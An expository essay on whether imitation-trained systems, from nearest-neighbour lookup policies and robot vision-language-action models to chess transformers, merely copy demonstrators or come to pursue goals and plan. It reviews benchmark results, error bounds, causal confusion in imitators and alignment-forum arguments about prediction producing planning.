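Suppose a system describes each situation with $D$ measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and we want every possible situation to have a stored case within 0.1 on every measurement. One case covers at most a fraction $0.2^D$ of the possibilities, so we need at least $5^D$ cases. That is 25 for two measurements, about 9.8 million for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty.

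Even if the demonstrator's action changes at a limited rate as the situation changes, halving the typical error for $D$ measurements takes roughly $2^{D+2}$ times as many examples, which is 16 times for two measurements and about four million times for twenty. Stone showed in 1982 that no other method can improve on this scaling if a limited rate of change is all we know about the demonstrator. Neural networks have the same limit and do better only where the problem has more structure.

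In real problems, inputs often vary in far fewer ways than they have dimensions. A camera image has thousands of pixels, but if only a robot arm and a cup move, the images vary in perhaps ten ways. The number of examples a nearest-neighbour system needs depends on those ten, provided that its distance measure captures them.

Smoothness fails completely where the best action flips between two nearly identical situations, as it does when somebody locks a door. In the building with 20 doors, each layout has 20 neighbours that differ from it by one lock, and any of those locks may close the best route. A fixed weight for each door can't deal with this, because a lock on door 7 matters only if the best route would otherwise go through door 7, and that depends on the other 19. A distance measure that always put the right case nearest would have to group the layouts that share a best first turn.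 To build it, someone would have to solve the route-finding problem. (A chess tablebase avoids all this by storing every position, so that the nearest case is always an exact match.)

Networks can have the same problem. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D²PPO*, studied robot arms whose policies failed at grasping when two camera views looked alike but required different movements. The network represented the two views almost identically, so the policy produced the same movement for both. Zou and colleagues added a training loss term that pushes representations apart. Before any reinforcement learning, success rose by 3.4% on the easiest of four simulated tasks and by up to 36.2% on the hardest.

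Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, derived a bound that shows how much coverage a lookup policy needs. Their system mixes the action of the nearest stored case with the output of a trained network, and gives the stored action a weight of $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the distance to that case and $\lambda$ is 10. Call the possible situation that lies farthest from every stored case the most isolated state, and its distance $d^I$. Over $H$ steps, the system's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

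$$\min\left\{H,\; H^2\left(1-e^{-\lambda d^I}\right)\right\}$$

With 100 steps worth at most one point each, the shortfall cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if it is below 100. That requires $d^I$ to be below about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a rich domain, some situation will surely be farther than that from anything in memory. The proof also bounds only the difference between two policies of this particular design. It applies to the demonstrator only if the demonstrator, too, takes nearly the same action as the one stored in the closest case whenever that case is very close. This condition fails when a locked door makes the demonstrator act differently in a situation that is otherwise very close to a stored one.

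### A robot arm that looks up its movements

*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) found that lookup does very well on a popular benchmark for moving objects with a robot arm, though on theory alone one would expect it to do badly.

A VLA, or vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a network that already handles images and text, train it on large collections of robot recordings, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target tasks. Many test the result on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm with 50 demonstrations per task. LIBERO-Plus repeats the tasks with altered camera angles, starting poses, wording, lighting, backgrounds, image noise or object layouts.

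Grachev and colleagues stored every second frame of 1,693 demonstrations from 40 LIBERO tasks, about 137,000 moments, each with the short run of movements that followed it. The distance between two moments combined the camera images, the arm's pose, the instruction, the time since the start and the recent past. They compared images using a small network that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs, and they trained no policy. At every control step, the program retrieved the 13 nearest moments, at most one from each demonstration, and averaged their movements, giving more weight to closer moments and less to movements that disagreed with the dominant group. They ran this program and nine publicly available vision-language-action models (VLAs) through 2,000 attempts on LIBERO and 420 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus.

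The table gives success rates in per cent for the lookup and three of the nine VLAs. The last three columns are parts of LIBERO-Plus.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | New wording | New starting pose | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 91.7 | 82.4 | 98 | 58 | 67 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 97.7 | 85.5 | 92 | 78 | 83 |
| X-VLA | 94.5 | 64.5 | 77 | 83 | 57 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 90.6 | 25.7 | 33 | 15 | 42 |

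The best of the trained models, $\pi_{0.5}$, beat the lookup by six points on LIBERO and by three on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the tasks. Only one other VLA beat the lookup on LIBERO-Plus, and every VLA's score fell more than the lookup's from LIBERO to LIBERO-Plus.

The last three columns matter more for the question of goals. The lookup handled new wording excellently, but new wording changes only what the system receives, not what it should do. The lookup fell well behind $\pi_{0.5}$ when the arm started in another pose or the objects were elsewhere, since the old movements may no longer work in those cases. These two changes most resemble the courier's locked door. Each column covers only 60 tasks, so a figure near 60% could be off by about 12 points either way.

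Grachev and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what it depended on. Copying only the single nearest moment lowered success on LIBERO from 91.7% to 78.6%. With a tenth of the demonstrations, or about four per task, overall success was 77.4%, and success on the long tasks fell from 81.4% to 48.6%. Leaving out the instruction reduced overall success to 64.6%. About four fifths of that loss came from a group of ten tasks that share one scene, where success fell from 97.6% to 8.8%, about the rate expected from doing one of the ten at random. The picture is the same in these tasks but the right action differs, so the system needs the instruction to tell them apart. Comparing raw pixels instead of image features reduced overall success to 57.2%, with no successes in the group of tasks where several small objects lie in the same scene.

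Fine-tuning a VLA can improve the distance measure it provides. Grachev and colleagues discarded the part of each VLA that generates movements and used the remaining image-and-language part to find neighbours. For Evo-1, one of the nine VLAs, lookup succeeded in 35.5% of LIBERO-Plus tasks with the original network and 72.6% with the fine-tuned one, while the complete model succeeded in 71.4%. With the network from $\pi_0$-FAST, lookup succeeded in 74.0%, compared with 25.7% for the complete model, so the network contained information about the right movement that the model's output stage wasn't using. But fine-tuning can also make the measure much worse. With the network from $\pi_0$, it reduced lookup's success rate on LIBERO from 86.9% to 17.9%, apparently because moments from different stages of a task had become hard to tell apart.

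To judge a distance measure without running the robot, they defined local action consistency:

$$\mathrm{LAC} = 1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference in action from the } k \text{ nearest cases}}{\text{mean squared difference in action from all cases of the same task}}$$

The score is 1 if the neighbours' actions match the true one exactly, and 0 if they predict it no better than actions from random moments in the same task. The ruined $\pi_0$ network scored 0.55, and every other measure scored between 0.76 and 0.88. When Grachev and colleagues trained a simple adjustment of the image features to raise this score, lookup reached 93.0% on LIBERO and 81.7% on LIBERO-Plus. An engineer can therefore obtain a good distance measure from demonstrations alone, without labels for which attempts succeeded.

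Outcomes played a small part in the main experiment. A tuning program tried 24 combinations of settings, such as the number of neighbours, and Grachev and colleagues kept the one with the highest success rate. All the starting positions used for tuning were also in the final test, but the success rate on the test's other starting positions was 91.6%, so the overlap hardly inflated the result.

Grachev and colleagues tested only in simulation, and their work is a preprint from a company, Sereact. Two of the weaker VLAs, $\pi_0$ and SmolVLA, scored below what their developers had reported, which may mean that the public versions differ from the originals. The demonstrations cover LIBERO's situations densely, and most alterations in LIBERO-Plus leave the demonstrated movements usable. The researchers warn against concluding that lookup would generalise broadly across robot tasks.

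### Networks that behave like lookup tables

If lookup does nearly as well as a trained network, the network may be doing something similar. Grachev and colleagues compared the movements of eight VLAs with what lookup would have done at the same moment. Lookup explained 78% of the variation in human demonstrations that it had not stored, and between 63% and 93% of the variation in the VLAs' movements. Five of the eight VLAs were closer to the lookup than the people were. This fits with copying, but a network that had learned the typical movement for each situation would also be closer to an average of neighbours than any one person is, because people's movements include quirks and tremors.

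He, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on a real robot arm in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in many small steps, guided by camera images, until a sequence of movements is left. The team trained one to grasp a cup, with one demonstration at each of 30 positions and none in a square in the middle of the table. They then put the cup between the recorded positions, slid it through the square, moved it out of the fixed camera's view, added other objects, and replaced that camera's image with a photograph of a cat or a dog.

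They scored each resulting movement by dividing its distance from the closest recorded movement by the distance between the two closest recordings, then subtracting the result from 1. An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. The network almost exactly repeated one recording in every test. When the cup stood between four known positions, it replayed the movement for one of the four, whereas a policy that generalised would have aimed between them. It also replayed a grasp when shown a cat.

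He and colleagues then built a lookup table that uses a small network to measure how similar images are. The table and the diffusion policy both completed the grasp in every trial with the cup at a recorded position, while a lookup on raw pixels succeeded in 63.3%. The table took about 0.009 seconds to choose a movement, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy. The table can also return no action when nothing in memory is similar enough, whereas the diffusion policy always produced a movement.

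This evidence comes from only one task with 30 demonstrations, and other imitation-trained networks behave differently on the same data. A later version of the work, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), adds two such networks. ACT, a transformer that predicts short runs of movements, interpolated between recordings but coped badly with unfamiliar images. GR00T, a VLA with extensive earlier training, interpolated and also coped with unfamiliar images. Memorising is one possible result of behavioural cloning, and it seems most likely when a large network learns from few examples with no earlier training.

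### Games, grippers and legs

Sridhar and colleagues tested the simplest form of lookup, called Retrieve and Play, which finds the closest stored moment and repeats its action. They compared it with generalist agents, networks trained on recordings from many games and robot tasks, and ran the tests in environments new to those agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, Retrieve and Play with 100 demonstrations scored 0.81 at closing a box with a simulated arm and 0.33 at picking an object out of a bin. JAT, an open reproduction of Google DeepMind's agent Gato, scored 0 on both tasks, and no more than 0.01 after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. REGENT, which adds a trained network to the lookup, scored 0.93 and 0.67.

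In the video games, the experimenters made the game randomly repeat the player's previous action, on 5% of steps in Atari games and 20% in another set, so that a blind replay of one recording would soon stop matching the state of the game. Retrieve and Play still did well because it uses the current observation at every step. It and every other method did poorly in two Atari games that last about ten times as long as Pong. These results partly reflect how poorly generalist agents handled new environments in 2024.

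Lookup did much worse with simulated walking robots. Pfeifer and colleagues found that copying the single nearest action scored below behavioural cloning on all four of their locomotion tasks. On the two-legged walker, lookup scored 419 and cloning scored 2,658. On a four-legged robot, lookup's score was negative. A weighted average of neighbours did better than a single neighbour on every task, but it beat cloning on only one. A likely reason for the contrast with robot arms is that an arm has more time to recover from an error. If it stops short of a box, it can stay there until the program finds a better match. A walker that copies a slightly wrong push may fall before the next few lookups can correct it.

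Their own method, in which a trained network adjusts each neighbour's action to the present situation, scored 4,894 on the walker. To see why this helped, Pfeifer and colleagues examined six runs in which cloning failed and their method succeeded. When the two methods began to behave differently, the situation was rarer than 99% of the training data, but its difference from the neighbours was typical in size and direction. They also built a maze in which places close together could require opposite movements. Their method succeeded in 57% of attempts at the maze, compared with 25% for cloning.

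In a block-stacking task, the method worked best with about 500 neighbours out of 4,200 stored moments. It can produce movements that nobody recorded, so it does more than copy stored actions. But it still predicts only what the demonstrator would do, not what the movement will lead to.

### What success by lookup shows

A lookup program that does no planning succeeds in 91.7% of attempts on LIBERO, so another program's 97.7% is weak evidence that it plans or pursues a goal. Grachev and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers report a lookup score beside every VLA's score. Comparing the scores doesn't show how the VLA works, though. GR00T and the diffusion policy can both grasp a cup, and it took tests with the cup in new places to show that only one of them was replaying recordings.

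A lookup system also makes it easier to distinguish behaviour from planning than a neural network does, because we know exactly what the program computes. Within the range of its recordings, it is sensitive to outcomes. If somebody moves the cup to another recorded position, the arm goes there, because a person once reached for a cup in that place. An observer of the kind Orseau and colleagues describe would probably class the system as an agent, since "it is trying to follow the instruction" is a far shorter description than a list of 137,000 stored moments. But the system does not plan, because its search only minimises the distance to a stored situation. A program that looked up the results of past actions and used them to choose what to do would be a different kind of system.

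If someone reversed the arm's controls, the program would keep retrieving the old commands and the arm would move away from the cup. Like the cloned courier, the program adapts to such a change only if people make new recordings.

A better test of goal pursuit than LIBERO would therefore include tasks that require movements nobody recorded. A system that only copies whole stored actions will fail them. But success would not prove that a system plans, because the method of Pfeifer and colleagues handles some unrecorded situations by adjusting a neighbour's action. Such adjustment becomes a less plausible explanation for success the further the required movement is from anything in the recordings.

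## What an imitator takes over from a goal-directed demonstrator

When an operator steers the courier towards door A, she wants a parcel to reach the office, but the recording contains only camera images and steering. Very different policies fit that recording equally well. The courier could repeat her movements, turning left after eleven metres wherever it starts. It could learn a rule that responds to circumstances, such as "go to A, or to B if the lamp on A is red". Or it could take over her goal and work out for itself how to get parcels to the office.

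On an ordinary morning all these couriers behave alike. If the starting point moves by two metres, the courier that repeats movements hits a wall. If the lamp fails while A is locked, the courier with the rule drives to the wrong door. A courier with the goal can find B in both cases if it can detect the lock, and it could also use a door C that opened after the recordings ended.

A system can pass some standard tests by repeating recorded movements, without pursuing a goal. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and an average score of −110 or higher counts as solving the task. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, recorded the actions from one successful run and replayed them blindly in 100 other runs. The average score was −104.87, which is high enough to count as solving the task.

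Flexible copying doesn't require deliberation. Psychologists distinguish copying to get a result (the instrumental stance) from copying because that is how things are done (the ritual stance). In *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue that trial-and-error learning can produce both kinds of copying in systems that don't deliberate.

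### Inferring the goal and planning for it

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to copy the demonstrator's goal explicitly by looking for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. The program then searches for the policy that earns the most reward. If it does so by planning at run time, the result is a consequentialist agent in the strict sense, with an objective that comes from demonstrations.

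A widely used version, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that demonstrators choose better routes more often, but not always. If $R(\tau)$ is the reward of route $\tau$, then in a building with fixed routes

$$P(\tau)=\frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp(R(\tau'))}$$

Suppose the route through A takes two minutes, the route through B takes three, and each minute reduces the reward by $c$. The operators then choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-c})$. They chose it 95% of the time, so $c=\log 19$, or about 2.9. A planner with this reward, inferred from their choices, takes A every morning that it is open, because it treats the operators' occasional use of B as a mistake. When A is locked, the planner takes B, even if no recording contains a locked door, as long as it has a map from another source that shows which routes are open.

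Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If A was open in every recording, a reward of 2.9 for passing through A, with no penalty for time, predicts the same choices as the delivery goal. If A is later locked, a planner with that reward might wait outside all day or try to force the door. A cloned courier that has learned the wrong thing drives to A and stops, whereas the planner uses everything it knows to get through. A few recordings of operators who found A locked and went to B would make the delivery goal much more probable. Researchers also add assumptions, such as a preference for simple rewards, to choose between explanations that fit equally well.

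The planner can also lose information by correcting apparent mistakes. If the operators used B on mornings when a crowd blocked A, and the camera missed the crowd, their choice of B was sensible and the planner will get stuck by taking A.

### How errors grow over a long task

A cloned courier has no goal to steer back towards, so it depends on staying close to what the operators did. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classical bound on its errors in 2010. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$ meets. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

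$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of $\varepsilon=0.01$ over $T=100$ steps, the extra cost can be up to 100. No run of 100 steps can cost more than 100 anyway, so 99% accuracy guarantees nothing about the total cost. For a task of ten steps, the same accuracy limits the extra cost to 1.

The square allows for errors that spoil the rest of the run. Suppose the courier makes an error with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers from one. Over 100 steps, it will spend an average of about 37 steps off course. If it recovered immediately after each error, the average would be only 1. Recovery is hard to learn from skilled demonstrators because their recordings contain few errors, and so few examples of how to correct them.

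In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action she would have taken, and these examples go into the training data. If the expert can recover from any single error with little loss, the learner's extra loss grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

Foster and colleagues found that ordinary cloning needs no such help if it uses the logarithmic loss, the total reward is limited, the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, and the set of policies to choose from does not become more complicated as the task gets longer. The last condition holds, for example, if one network with a fixed number of parameters chooses every action.

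A simple case shows why an imitator's loss need not grow with the length of the task. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and we have 1,000 recorded runs and a million candidate policies that are equally consistent. A candidate that departs from the demonstrator in 2% of runs has a chance of $0.98^{1000}$, less than two in a billion, of matching every recording, so probably none of the million does. Training keeps a candidate that fits all the recordings, and that candidate almost certainly departs in fewer than 2% of runs. If a delivery is worth one point in total, the courier then loses less than 0.02 points on average, whether the route has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a point, the possible loss grows with the number of steps $T$, but not with $T^2$.

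This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. A policy that is wrong at 1% of steps may depart from the demonstrator in most runs of 100 steps, and the calculation gives the number of recordings needed to rule out such policies. But the calculation assumes that future runs come from the same source as the recorded ones. A cloned courier can match the demonstrator on every such run and still drive to A on the first morning that A is locked.

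### When an imitator treats its own actions as evidence

A model that predicts the demonstrator perfectly can still fail as an imitator if the demonstrator knew something that the recordings leave out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box she opened and what was inside, but the records omit what she knew. Before she acts, the model gives each box a one-half probability of being opened. Once she opens a box, it correctly predicts that the prize is inside.

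Now the model itself has to choose. It picks a box at random and, if it handles its own choice as it handled hers, predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picked. The right probability is still one half. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box opened. The notation $do(a)$ means that somebody set the action without using the expert's knowledge. Then

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

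The expert's action is evidence about the boxes because her knowledge caused it. The model's own action is not.

Over many steps the mistake can reinforce itself. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and each of the others on 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator, which doesn't know the best arm, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by six, and the failure divides them only by three. The probability rises to 33%, and each further failed pull of arm 3 raises it again.

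Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each method. One run with the faulty method settled on the best arm, and the other two spent most of their pulls on bad ones. All three runs with the correct method were pulling mostly the best arm by the end. Three runs are weak evidence, but the pattern matches what the arithmetic predicts.

The corrected imitator shows how much goal-like behaviour imitation can produce. At each step it samples a guess about which arm is best from its current probabilities, then acts as the expert would if that guess were true (Thompson sampling). Although the expert never had to explore, the imitator tries different arms, abandons those that fail and, under broad conditions, ends up acting like the expert. It uses the payouts only as evidence about what the expert would have done, not as a reward to maximise.

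Language models face the same problem when they continue text they wrote themselves. Ortega and colleagues invented a conversation in which a fast-food assistant says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when asked. People who state what is on a menu have usually read it, so their statements are good evidence about the menu, while a model's earlier guess is not evidence. The problem should be small when the observations already reveal what the demonstrator knew, as when the courier's camera shows the lock clearly.

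One remedy resembles DAgger. During training the learner chooses an action, the expert reveals what she would have done, and the training makes the learner more likely to choose her action. DAgger's benefit shrinks as the learner's predictions become perfect, but here the learner needs the expert's corrections however good it is. Recordings alone are not enough in general, because once the learner departs from a recording, the rest of it no longer shows what would have happened. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

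Later methods make progress by assuming more about what is hidden. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reviews methods for handling hidden facts that the expert knows and that stay fixed throughout a run, and extends them to facts that change over time and are only partly known to the expert. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) uses causal diagrams to describe how the situations in an expert's data can differ from those the imitator's own actions produce.

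### An account of agency that starts from imitation

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) argues that imitation could replace reward maximisation as the foundation of agency. People learn much of what they can do from others, often without being given a score. In Ortega's main example, a cook learns by watching a chef, trying the next step, tasting the result and hearing corrections. The cook eventually makes dishes the chef never demonstrated.

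Ortega describes an idealised agent that considers essentially every computer program that could have generated the whole interaction, including both sides' actions. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then updates the weights based on what the world does, but not on its own actions. Whenever an action is due, a kind of coin toss decides whether the agent must supply it or the world does, as when the chef demonstrates the next step. The agent can't foresee the result of the toss, so it must use the same predictions for watching and for acting. It aims to take the action that the world would have supplied in its place.

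For this agent Ortega proves that

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}[D_t]\le r\,C,\qquad C=-\log w$$

where $D_t$ measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the target on its $t$-th turn, $w$ is the initial weight of the program that really generates the world's side, and $r$ is the highest odds that the agent has to act rather than watch. If that program is 1,000 bits long and has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, then $C$ is about 693. With a fair coin $r$ is 1, so if the chef's next step is always definite, the agent makes at most 693 wrong moves on average, however long it cooks. If it has to act nine times out of ten, the limit is about 6,240.

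The agent can't achieve this by memorising a finite list of answers, because the result also covers streams in which new questions keep arriving. It could, for example, learn the rule "given a description of a decision problem, output the plan with the highest expected reward", and on such problems it would then behave exactly as a maximiser does. A copied rule can be general enough to produce the same actions as a copied goal. Ortega treats reward maximisation as one habit among many that an imitator can pick up.

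No computer can run this agent, since it would have to weigh infinitely many programs. The guarantee also fails if the chef demonstrates only the easy steps, or if the agent can tell beforehand when its turn is coming. Language-model agents may often be able to tell, since a request addressed to an assistant looks different from ordinary text. Ortega doesn't claim that the agent is safe or that it earns the most reward. The bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes but not how harmful they are, so any one of the 693 could start a serious fire.

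### New situations with the same goal

Real imitators often fail when the goal stays the same but the situation changes. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Xueyang Zhou and colleagues tested this for robot arms by changing the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instructions and the surroundings in the LIBERO benchmark. Vision-language-action models that succeeded in over 90% of the original tasks fell to 0% in some of the altered ones. Some models had learned movements tied to a familiar scene, and still made the same grasping motions when the experimenters replaced the target with an unrelated object or the instructions with gibberish.

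Mazes allow a cleaner test because a program can calculate the best move from every square. Gavenski and Rodrigues built mazes of up to 5 by 5 squares and showed the learner an image of the whole maze, with the start, the goal and the learner's position marked. For the 5-by-5 size, they used 100 mazes for training and 100 others for testing. The demonstrations followed a shortest path from the bottom left corner to the top right. They then changed the walls but kept the start and goal in those corners, or kept the walls and moved the start, or moved both the start and the goal.

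The table gives success rates in per cent for behavioural cloning after 1,000 passes through the training data.

| Maze | Training mazes | New walls | New start | New start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 53 | 66 | 56 | 13 |
| 4 by 4 | 34 | 37 | 43 | 6 |
| 5 by 5 | 37 | 2 | 40 | 0 |

Gavenski and Rodrigues tried five other imitation methods, some of which practised in the training mazes. A textbook search program would solve all the test mazes, but none of these methods solved more than 5% of the 5-by-5 mazes with new walls, and none solved any with both a new start and a new goal.

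The zeros are weaker evidence against the learners than they seem. The goal was in the top right corner of every training maze, so "go to the top right" fits the demonstrations as well as "go to the marked square". The same ambiguity exists between "pass through A" and "deliver the parcel". The learners did not adopt the goal the experimenters intended, but nothing in the demonstrations distinguished it from the alternative.

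New walls are a fairer test, because the goal is in the same corner under either reading. The 2% figure there still partly reflects poor training, since the network had not mastered the mazes it trained on. After 10,000 passes, cloning solved all the training mazes and 34% of the new ones. With a larger image network, it solved 53% of the new ones. Some of the new mazes are easier than they look, though, because different mazes can share a route to the corner.

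Gavenski and Rodrigues also looked at which training images the original networks treated as most similar to a new one. For the methods closest to plain supervised learning, these images tended to show similar walls around the agent, even when the agent was in a different part of the maze. This suggests a rule based on nearby walls, which will often work but can lead the agent into a dead end that a planner would foresee. They conclude that longer training and a better network improved recognition of situations but did not teach the network to navigate. The gap between success rates of 100% and 53% supports this conclusion, although success rates alone can't show what the network computes.

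### Doing better than the demonstrators

Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024) that a chess imitator can outperform everyone it learned from by mostly choosing the moves to which it gives the highest probability. This is a simpler explanation than that it took over their goal and found better ways to reach it. The transformer was trained to predict moves in online games between players rated up to 1,000, but it played at a level of about 1,500 when it chose moves this way. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95% of the available points.

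Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% divide equally between three different mistakes. A model that predicts them accurately gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.2. If it samples moves with these probabilities, it plays like a typical member of the group. Engineers can sharpen the probabilities with a setting called temperature, written $\tau$:

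$$p_i^{(\tau)}=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the move probabilities are unchanged. At 0.2, the best move has a probability of 0.91, and near 0 the model plays it almost every time. Lowering the temperature works like a vote in which each player's mistakes are outvoted by the others, and it doesn't require the model to predict where a move will lead.

A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If most players fall for the same trap, the model will fall for it more reliably than they do. Zhang and colleagues found no comparable improvement when they trained on players rated up to 1,500, and attributed this to less variety in the data. Similarly, the courier always goes to A at a low temperature, which is better than the operators' 95% while A is open. When A is locked, it never arrives, whereas it arrived one time in twenty before the temperature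 was lowered.

Playing better than the demonstrators is therefore poor evidence of planning. Good moves that hardly any demonstrator would have found in the same position would be stronger evidence, because averaging the demonstrators' moves would suppress them.

### Directed at the goal, or at whatever the human does?

Rohin Shah argued on the Alignment Forum in early 2019 that useful AI systems need not be goal-directed. When the discussion turned to systems that imitate humans, one objection was that humans are at least partly goal-directed. To predict what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, an imitator seemingly has to do the same kind of reasoning as that person, which would make it goal-directed too. An imitator that can't handle unfamiliar situations is more like a tool than an agent.

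Another participant saw a difference that matters for safety even if the objection is right. A person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving her own aims, while a more capable imitator should only get better at predicting her as she is now.

The objection seems too strong for the systems tested so far. The better-trained maze network handled half of the unfamiliar mazes, and a rule about nearby walls might account for that. The objection has more force in a rich domain, because such rules are not enough there. An imitator that reliably predicts a planning human in very unfamiliar situations must somehow reach the conclusions she reaches by planning. Even then, it need not share her goals, just as an actor can work out what a character would do to win a war without trying to win one.

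Suppose the courier's building has a service lift that would halve the delivery time, but the operators don't know about it. A courier directed at delivering parcels would use the lift as soon as it found out what the lift was for, while one directed at doing whatever the operators do would leave it alone. A locked door doesn't distinguish the two couriers, because an operator who finds A locked goes to B, and so both couriers go to B. A test that distinguishes them has to use a situation in which the demonstrator's own limits keep her from doing better.

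Inverse reinforcement learning followed by planning produces the courier that takes the lift, if its map includes one. Ortega's idealised agent corresponds to the other courier, because its target is what the world would have done in its place. In behavioural cloning, the training loss penalises taking the lift if the operators repeatedly passed it without using it. If the lift appears in no recording, both couriers have the same loss, and how the network generalises determines which one training produces.

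## Does learning to imitate produce planning inside the model?

A courier meant to make deliveries and one meant to do whatever the operators do must both find routes through layouts that nobody recorded. The operators find such routes by planning, so some writers on AI have concluded that a good enough imitator must plan too, even if nobody designed it to.

### From prediction to planning

The argument starts from the claim that to predict what a planner will do in a new situation, a system must reach the same conclusion as the planner. In a complex domain, the right action depends on too many combinations of details for a stored list or a simple rule to supply it. A reliable predictor in such a domain must therefore compute something that serves the same function as planning. For example, a system that correctly predicts the operators' route in any of the million layouts of the 20-door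 building has in effect solved the route-finding problem.

Christiano reconstructed this argument in 2016, while trying to locate his disagreement with Yudkowsky, and thought it mostly right. He wrote that the behaviour of an intelligent agent is in some sense a universal example of something that is hard to predict without consequentialism. So a designer who says that a safe system "just" needs a predictor may not have made the problem any easier. The predictor probably contains a consequentialist, and nobody understands how it works, because a brute-force search through possible networks produced it.

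Christiano was unsure which prediction problems need this. He mentioned a rule of thumb that engineers can directly train a network to do anything a human can do in a tenth of a second. He used "consequentialist" to mean only that a policy's behaviour is optimised for some consequence, which is a weaker claim than that the network searches over outcomes internally.

Christiano rejected the conclusions about research that he thought Yudkowsky drew from the argument. As he understood it, Yudkowsky wanted researchers to concentrate on the new difficulties that future techniques would bring. Christiano preferred to start with existing techniques, because researchers have a concrete model of them to work on. He also thought an AI that defers to people could start with a mistaken decision theory and still end up with the right one.

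In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone compiling a list of products and their prime factors can pick 43 and 47, multiply them and write "2021, 43, 47". A model that predicts the list from left to right sees 2021 first and has to factor it. Scientists only have to observe the results they report in a paper, but a model has to predict them. An author may also spend hours on a passage that GPT-4 has to predict one word at a time, with perhaps 200 serial steps per word. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, so a model can keep lowering its loss by improving beyond the human level.

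His example also shows that this establishes little about any actual model. A network could lower its loss by factoring the product of two very large primes, but Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't manage it. Commenters on the essay objected that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to what a limited system will achieve. One added that people also face prediction tasks without an upper limit, such as predicting what they will see, and get by without doing them perfectly.

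### Where the argument could fail

The weakest premise may be that only something like planning can predict a planner in a rich domain. Thousands of shallow rules together might predict one fairly well, even though no single rule could. A chess network could learn from the arrangement of the pieces alone that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed, and combine this with many similar patterns. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that neural networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general method. A chess network that relies on heuristics will fail in some unusual positions, but an imitator can have a low average loss despite such failures.

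Training may also stop before it finds a planner. Suppose that operators take the usual route on 99 mornings out of 100 and have to plan a detour on the other. A courier that gives the usual route a probability of 0.99 every day has an average loss of about 0.056 at that junction. One that plans, and always predicts the detour correctly, has a loss of zero. Planning can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.056, so training may reduce other errors first.

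A network with 15 layers can also do only 15 rounds of computation before it produces an output, whereas an ordinary search program may examine thousands of positions one after another. To search within a single pass, the network would have to do so in parallel. A language model can get round this limit by writing out intermediate steps, since each new word gives it another pass through the network.

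In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn to search. They gave small transformers a list of connections between points, a start and a goal, and trained them to predict the next point on a path to the goal. This is behavioural cloning of a perfect route-finder, with a practically unlimited supply of examples. When the researchers chose the training examples well, the networks learned the task. For every point, a network tracked which other points could be reached from it, and each layer combined these sets into larger ones. If each layer doubled the distance covered, ten layers could cover a path of about a thousand steps.

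On larger graphs, however, the networks had increasing trouble learning the task. Neither adding parameters nor letting them write out the search step by step solved this. The obstacle was therefore probably the difficulty of finding the search method by training, rather than a shortage of steps. These were small networks trained only on graphs, so the result may not carry over to large language models. But it does show that training can fail to produce a search procedure even when the demonstrator is perfect and examples are plentiful.

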